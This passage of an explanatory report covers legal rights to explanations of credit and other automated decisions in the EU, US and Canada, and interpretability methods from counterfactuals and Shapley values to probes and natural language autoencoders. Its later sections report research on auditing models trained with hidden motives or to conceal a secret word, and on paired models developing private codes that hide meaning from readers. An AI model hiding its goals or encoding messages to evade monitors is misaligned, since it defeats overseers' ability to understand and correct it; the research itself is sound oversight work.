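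An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed: her data, the formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

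The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, so the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that shows CK which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

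A company that claims that information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of the law, concludes that the EU's right to an explanation "now has content", while India has no such right.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a credit bureau might argue that it only calculates scores and that the lender decides. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the CJEU's 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

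### What a counterfactual shows

The judges' suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. The usual method looks for the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision. If $d$ measures the distance between two applications and the lender approves scores of 2 or more, the computer solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 2$$

The refused applicant from the first section had an income of 40,000 dollars, debts of 30,000 and a score of 1. Several changes would have got her the loan:

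| Change | Extra income | Less debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | $2,000 | none |
| Fewest dollars in total | none | $1,430 |
| Shortest straight-line distance | $680 | $950 |

All three explanations are true, so which one she hears depends on how the lender defines distance. The lender could easily give her several. It should also test each one on the network that refused her rather than on a surrogate model.

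*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that counterfactuals take little computation and can be calculated for any model without looking inside it. However, they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. Suppose the applicant's debts were really 20,000 dollars, but the lender recorded them wrongly. With the right figure, her score would have been 6. If the lender tells her only that another 2,000 dollars of income would have been enough, she may look for extra work instead of correcting her file.

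European applicants can guard against this by also asking for a copy of their data. The CJEU notes that a separate part of the same article gives them the right to check their data.

A Shapley ranking could meet part of the CJEU's standard, since it is short and lists the data that mattered. The lender would have to remove features independently, because a conditional ranking may list data that the network never used and so fail to describe the principles "actually applied". A ranking also doesn't show how far different data would have changed the result, and the sign of a score can mislead an applicant about what to do next.

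A list of similar past applicants comes least close to what the judgment requires. It doesn't show which of the applicant's own data the lender used, and it contains other people's personal data, which a court or regulator might have to examine before the applicant could see the list.

### The AI Act after the delay

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Article 13 concerns the lender as the system's user. It requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Developers could include attributions, but a lender would learn more from tests of whether those attributions are faithful to the particular network it uses.

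Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the applicant can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a loan officer makes on the basis of the system's output. An attribution might identify the main elements, but it can't describe the system's role. For that, the lender would have to say who saw the score, whether they could override it, and how often they do. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively.

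In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date Article 13 starts to apply to credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

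An applicant would still be unwise to rely on Article 86 now, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption would let a private lender put a network into service in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The courts may read the exemption more narrowly.

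The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive may help borrowers sooner. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of the decision. National laws under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

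Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors that it actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

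Lenders can choose among methods for finding the principal reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary approves two methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who narrowly passed or all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Debts | 20 | 25 | 30 |

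In this invented example, her credit history is the main reason under the first method, because she is 8 points short on history and 5 on debts. Under the second, her debts are the main reason, because she is 10 points short on debts and 4 on history. A notice has room for both factors, but if the system scores a dozen, the choice of average can determine which ones the notice leaves out.

Because this score is a sum of separate points for each factor, these gaps equal the Shapley values with the sign reversed, when the applicants in the comparison group are the baselines and features are removed independently. Shapley rankings therefore extend a method that regulators already accept, which is the best legal argument for them. The commentary also allows other methods with substantially similar results, which probably rules out comparing the applicant with one conveniently chosen borrower.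 But a network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so it has no point gaps to compare another method's results with.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure of this kind proposed by a US bank. It considers notices of a fixed length and ranks them by their mean B-Shap contribution, a Shapley value measured against a baseline. They conclude that the law and the form of the notice support some of the bank's choices, but that neither these nor the mathematical properties of Shapley values can justify the others. They also read the regulation and its purpose as requiring faithful reasons. A ranking that changes when the lender retrains its network can still meet this requirement, as long as it describes the network that made the decision.

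A counterfactual alone would be risky under American law because it could leave out a principal reason for the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant only that she needed 2,000 dollars more income, even though her debts were a principal reason. A list of similar past borrowers would not satisfy the law, because a past borrower is not a factor that the lender scored.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces these rules for many lenders. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, it warned that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse vague reasons, and that lenders can't just tick the closest item on a sample form. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The statute and Regulation B didn't change, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less guidance on what this requires when they use a neural network.

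The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July 2026, doesn't change the duty to give reasons. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. An applicant who suspects discrimination can therefore rely less on outcome statistics under this regulation, so accurate reasons matter more to her.

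### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers all their models, including AI. OSFI expects stricter controls for riskier models.

OSFI's guidance doesn't require a fixed level of explainability. The level an institution needs may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations, and its possible impact on customers. Reviewers who are independent of the developers should check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. For "black box" models, institutions should consider whether they need other controls. They may approve a model with known weaknesses if they compensate for them, for example by limiting its use. In a letter about the final version,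 OSFI says it added guidance on explainability because institutions had asked for more.

The guideline gives refused applicants no right to an explanation. It tells institutions to pass explanatory outputs to the "appropriate stakeholders", but it defines model stakeholders as people involved in a model's lifecycle, use and governance, such as its developers, reviewers and users.

Attribution and kernel methods suit this duty better than the others because the person reading the explanations is a specialist with access to the model and time to test it. A reviewer could use the average gradient outer product to look for suspect features, test those features on the network itself, and retrain the network to see whether its explanations are stable. Even a list of influential past borrowers could help her find bad records, since she is allowed to open their files.

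### Proving that a refusal was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and wants to know what to change. An applicant who contests the decision believes she would have repaid the loan and needs evidence for this.

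They argue that common explanations provide only weak evidence. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a rejected applicant's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some applications like hers, but it may be wrong about the larger loans and right to refuse hers. Similarly, a counterfactual may show that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant. If the two should get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. The lender could also reply that any cutoff separates some people who are nearly alike.

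Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Incorrect data:** the lender would have approved her if it had had the right information.
- **Conflicting models:** other models with equally good support would have approved her.
- **Overlooked evidence:** a fact that the model doesn't consider would overturn the decision.

Incorrect data is probably the most practical of these. An applicant who finds the mistake in her file can ask the lender to rerun the network with the right figure, as in the example where her score rose from 1 to 6. Conflicting models are harder to use, because she can't train them herself. If 8 of 20 equally good models would approve her, the refusal was partly luck, but the lender could average all 20 and refuse her again. Overlooked evidence, such as a signed contract for a better job, requires a person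 at the lender who will consider it, but no explanation of the network.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. The CJEU's judgment clearly supports this for incorrect data but doesn't mention alternative models, so a lender would probably resist a request to train them.

The table compares what each kind of disclosure would tell the applicant.

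| Disclosure | What was used? | Was it wrong? | What could she change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley ranking | The main features | Only if a feature looks out of place | Not reliably |
| Similar past applicants | Not shown | Rarely | Not shown |
| Tested counterfactual | Only the features it changes | Rarely | Yes, while the model stays the same |
| Copy of her data | What the lender held, but not how much it mattered | Yes, if a record is false | Not shown |

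### Are technical explanations enough?

Several papers from 2026 argue that these explanations don't meet legal duties to explain a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a real challenge to a decision because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. This claim is too strong, because a tested counterfactual is the output of the same network on a changed application, and exact Shapley values are averages of such outputs. The paper also repeats a criticism from 2017 that data protection rights don't require explanations to be faithful, which is harder to maintain now that the CJEU requires lenders to explain the principles "actually applied".

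*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on. It calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but no one really benefits. American credit denial notices show how this can happen. A lender that gives "length of residence" as its reason may have fully met its duty, but the applicant doesn't learn whether her record is right or how long she would have to stay at her address to be approved.

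The paper closest to the opposite view is *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026). A legal expert sorted the Act's requirements by features such as who receives an explanation and what it has to cover, and the paper ranks methods by how well their properties match these requirements. The ranking could help a lender choose a method, but it measures only potential compliance, because a method with suitable properties can still give an unfaithful explanation of a particular network. The paper also does not cover how lenders should present the results to customers.

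The legal texts support technical explanations more than these critics suggest. A Shapley ranking with an approved comparison group can probably meet the American duty. In Europe, a few tested counterfactuals and a plain account of the data used may well satisfy the CJEU. A lender that wanted applicants to be able to challenge a refusal would also send them their recorded data, rerun the network after any correction, and have someone with the power to change the decision read their replies.

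Even then, an applicant who understands exactly how the network used her postcode might object that it shouldn't count. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that only "justifiable AI" can fulfil the promise of a right to explanation in consumer cases like hers. A Shapley value can show how many points the postcode took off her score, but the lender has to justify using the postcode at all.

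## Do interpretable models or internal analysis give more?

A lender that has to justify every point it takes off a score could use an inherently interpretable model, in which anyone can read how many points each factor adds or subtracts. If the task needs a neural network, researchers can instead study its activations, the numbers its layers compute. Either approach is worth the effort only if it helps a particular person do a particular task better than attribution or kernel methods would.

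### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should base high-stakes decisions on a black box with an explanation attached. By explanation she means a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary, so an explanation that accompanies one must be wrong in some cases. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, a user can't tell whether her own case is among the 10 percent where they disagree.

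A model that reproduces every output of another model may still use different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, and accused COMPAS of depending on race because their model did. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race, which is correlated with age and criminal history. Conditional Shapley values can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, because it is correlated with features the model does use.

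This is a strong argument against treating a surrogate as if it were the network, but it doesn't apply to tested counterfactuals or exact Shapley values, which come from the network itself. Rudin objects to other explanations because they leave out too much. Heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in one photograph of a dog looked essentially the same, so they didn't show why a network would prefer one label to the other.

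Rudin also worries that a judge who can't see inside COMPAS may not know that it ignores how serious the current crime is, and that she has to allow for this herself. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If people mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a model that needs three facts.

### Reasons that come with the score

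One of Rudin's examples of an interpretable model scores the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for any arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. If $s$ is the total, the published table of risks follows the formula

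$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - s}}$$

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1 percent. If one of the arrests turns out to be somebody else's, he can work out on paper that his score falls to 1 point and his risk to 50 percent.

An algorithm chose these points from data. It looks for whole numbers $b_j$ between −10 and 10 that minimise

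$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log\!\Big(1 + e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Big) + \lambda \times (\text{number of nonzero } b_j)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that person was arrested again and −1 if not. The first term penalises bad predictions, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every feature the score uses. Finding the best whole numbers is a hard computational problem, but Rudin reports that specialised algorithms solve it within minutes for a moderate number of features.

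Additive models are more flexible, because each feature gets its own curve $g_j$ instead of a few points:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

Compared with a baseline $x'$, feature $j$ contributes $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give exactly this answer with that baseline, whereas they gave different answers for the bank's customer. The curve $g_j$ also contains information that an attribution lacks. Lender A's and lender B's models gave their applicants the same attribution, but in lender B's model some open credit helps and too much hurts. If lender B published the curve, its applicant would see that she was already past the peak.

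However, a readable model can still change when the bank retrains it. The bank's two equally accurate risk scores were both easy to read, but one gave the most weight to missed payments and the other to overdrafts.

### What readability costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. The best-known evidence is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary model. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that an open model can be about as accurate as a secret one, but not that three rules can match a neural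 network.

A 2018 contest on credit data from the company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on that data.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. The Rashomon effect, in which many different models are almost equally accurate, makes feature rankings unstable, but it also means that at least one of those models is probably simple. The argument is only probabilistic, and it is weakest for tasks where few models come close to the best accuracy.

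In a recent comparison, an interpretable model was noticeably less accurate than a neural network. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, posted July 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2 percent. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 0.734, and a neural network reached 0.792.

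A gap of this size would matter to applicants. Suppose the risk scores of defaulters and of good borrowers follow bell curves of the same width, and the lender wants to turn away half of the future defaulters. With the logistic regression, it would also refuse about 19 percent of the people who would have repaid, compared with 12.5 percent with the network. Among 20,000 applicants, the lender would wrongly refuse roughly 1,100 more people if it used the logistic regression.

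But the network treated groups less equally. Alcarva reports a disparate-impact ratio, which is the rate at which a disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome divided by the rate for other applicants, so 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. Training with a penalty for such differences raised it to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765. A lender that values both accuracy and equal treatment would therefore prefer this corrected model to the uncorrected logistic regression.

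The study doesn't refute Rudin, because a logistic regression is a fairly crude interpretable model. It normally gives each feature a single weight, so it can't represent a curve like lender B's unless an analyst prepares the data first. An additive model might have closed part of the gap. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

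Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems right for lenders, since the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model differs between datasets and each lender can measure it on its own data. Applicants and regulators could then argue about whether the black box's extra accuracy justifies the loss of interpretability.

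### Who gains from a readable model

The refused applicant gains most from an interpretable model. She can check the recorded facts, recalculate her score and see which changes would have got her the loan, without needing a surrogate or a choice of attribution method. A Shapley ranking or a list of similar borrowers gives her much less.

An auditor can read the whole of an interpretable model instead of sampling its behavior. In the pneumonia example, a scoring model would list asthma with a negative number, and a developer could delete that line. But the weight on a postcode doesn't show whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. The logistic regression in Alcarva's study excluded sensitive attributes and still had a ratio of 0.67, so an auditor has to compare outcomes between groups even when she can read every weight.

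A judge or doctor can see which facts an interpretable model leaves out and allow for them. It is less certain that this would improve their decisions, because Rudin's case rests on how the models work, not on experiments with their users. The clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment might have noticed the bias more easily in a scoring rule that gave everyone aged 80 or over extra points for pneumonia than in a heatmap that highlighted collarbones. Repeating the experiment with a biased score could test this.

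### When the inputs are pixels or words

Scores and curves help only if each feature means something by itself. Nobody could learn much from a table of points for 50,000 pixels, and a model that used only seven pixels would be useless. This is the main reply to Rudin, who accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and proposes a different kind of readable model for images.

Experts often explain a picture by pointing to its parts, and Rudin and several co-workers built networks that work similarly. One that classifies birds selects parts of its training images as prototypes during training, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how closely some part of the picture resembles each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

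This sum looks like a kernel machine, but the network calculates it directly, so there is no surrogate whose output could differ from the network's. However, the network also learns what counts as similar. A user can see that it matched one throat with another, but not whether the match was based on color, texture or lighting.

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of picture parts. One part of the network turns the input $x$ into scores for concepts that people have labelled, such as "fluid in the lungs", and a second part predicts the answer from these scores alone. If the second part is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and a radiologist who disagrees with a score can see how much it mattered. The developer has to pay for labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and a fixed list of concepts will miss some of what is in the images.

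### A language model with named concepts

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs reported an attempt to build a language model this way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They first built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens. They then trained the model with a layer of concepts just before its output. In simplified form, the score for the next word $y$ is

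$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\, e_k \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, $W_y$ is the output vector for the word, and $u$ contains whatever the named concepts leave out. Suppose "refuse" gets 2.0 from the concept "debt", 0.5 from "fraud" and 1.5 from the remainder. Its score is exactly 4.0, and it would be 2.0 if somebody switched "debt" off at this layer.

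Removing words to test their effect is also less of a problem in Steerling than in ordinary language models. It learned by filling in masked tokens, so a masked word is a normal input.

Madsen and colleagues found that Steerling's average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of that of open models of similar size, although those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. They tested that effect better by training a series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, and the larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on them.

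This is encouraging for language models, where Rudin's scores don't apply. But the decomposition is exact only from the concept layer onwards. The layers before it are still opaque, so a reader can't see why "debt" has that strength, or whether its direction also carries other information. The remainder $u$ has no named concepts. Madsen and colleagues' interpretability measures concern the model's structure, so good results don't show that a loan officer would catch more mistakes.

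Developers get the most immediate benefit. If an output depends on an unwanted concept, they can look up similar training text and weaken the concept without retraining the model. With ordinary attributions, they would know which words mattered but could not weaken the concept this way.

### Looking inside a finished network

Most networks in use have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts in their activations. The simplest tool is a concept probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a layer's activations whether a concept is present. The detectors of made-up answers that researchers built with recursive feature machines are probes, and so is the linear regression that did almost as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected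 harmful text better than single neurons, which generally did better than keyword search. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, probes also beat more sophisticated techniques. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, a probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. A probe could probably find the postcode in a credit network's early layers just because the postcode is one of the inputs.

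Probes only find concepts that somebody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders search without labels by learning a dictionary of directions $d_k$ and describing each activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, some interpretability tools helped auditors find a model's hidden motive by leading them to the training data that caused it. However, a dictionary can miss concepts, and someone has to study examples to name each direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a name that works well on some data may fail on other data. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview,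 sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet and haven't lived up to expectations.

They may also be unnecessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe and predict individual neurons in language models after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a related essay from the same company, Goodfire, Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to flawed network designs and weak tools. Cammarata reports that in one image network, ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, when almost none had been readable before. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

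Circuit tracing is meant to show how concepts affect each other from layer to layer. *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a forum post by nuppal (2026), explains how to replace the parts of GPT-2, an early language model, with dictionaries trained to reproduce what those parts do. Each concept has a direction that it reads from and one that it writes to, so a concept $i$ with strength $a_i$ directly contributes $a_i\, (\text{write}_i \cdot \text{read}_j)$ to a later concept $j$. The analyst follows the largest contributions from the input to the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues' best-known finding is that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes ahead. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the next line. But the replacement parts may not behave like the originals, so an analyst has to check that they match on the case in question.

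### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, $V$, turns an activation into a text, and the second, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

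$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

In the most relevant test, automated auditors examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up in dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the text descriptions did clearly better than those with other tools, but still usually failed. Without seeing the training data, they found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for the others.

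The method also helped developers fix a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Training-data attribution also aims to find such data, but it does so by scoring individual records, whereas here the researchers first learned from the descriptions what to look for.

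The descriptions can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the text the model was reading, although the general theme is usually right. The researchers also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted the edited description back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. The model's rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

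Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. The two copies could develop a private code in which, for instance, "a sunny day" means debt, and then recover the activation perfectly from a false sentence. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting with known answers. Pairs of models trained together consistently developed such codes, and two natural changes to the training did not prevent them.

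In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), outside researchers Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied the method to the difference in activations between a model and a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. But when they constructed activations by adding and subtracting words, the descriptions mostly named the result and rarely the subtracted word.

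Compute is another limit, since the method writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it describes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in July, which is simpler to apply. It uses one fixed matrix per layer to list concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Each matrix averages gradients over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they got more reliable results by grouping similar activations first.

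### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from its original aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them down into readable parts. Over the previous year, the team concentrated more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One practical reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Another reason is that investigations of unwanted behavior often depend on what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

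Neither decision proves that a full explanation is impossible, and Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than researchers had feared. But a hospital or lender that deploys a network today can't count on getting a full explanation of it soon.

For now, these tools are most useful to auditors and developers. An auditor can look for a motive or concept that nobody has named, which feature attribution can't do because it only scores the inputs. A developer can find a possible cause of a fault and test it by changing the activations or the training data. The AGOP may still be more useful to an auditor when a network uses tabular data, because it describes the network in terms of inputs such as income and debt, and because the best evidence for the newer tools comes from language models.

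A clinician checking one case can use a probe as a warning, but the probe doesn't give her a reason she can compare with the patient's symptoms. Concept-based explanations have helped clinicians in some small studies, but other results were mixed.

The refused applicant gains least from internal analysis because she has no access to the activations, and if the lender sent her a description of them, she couldn't tell whether it was true. If the description mentioned her postcode, the lender would still have to change the postcode and rerun the model to find out whether it had affected the decision.
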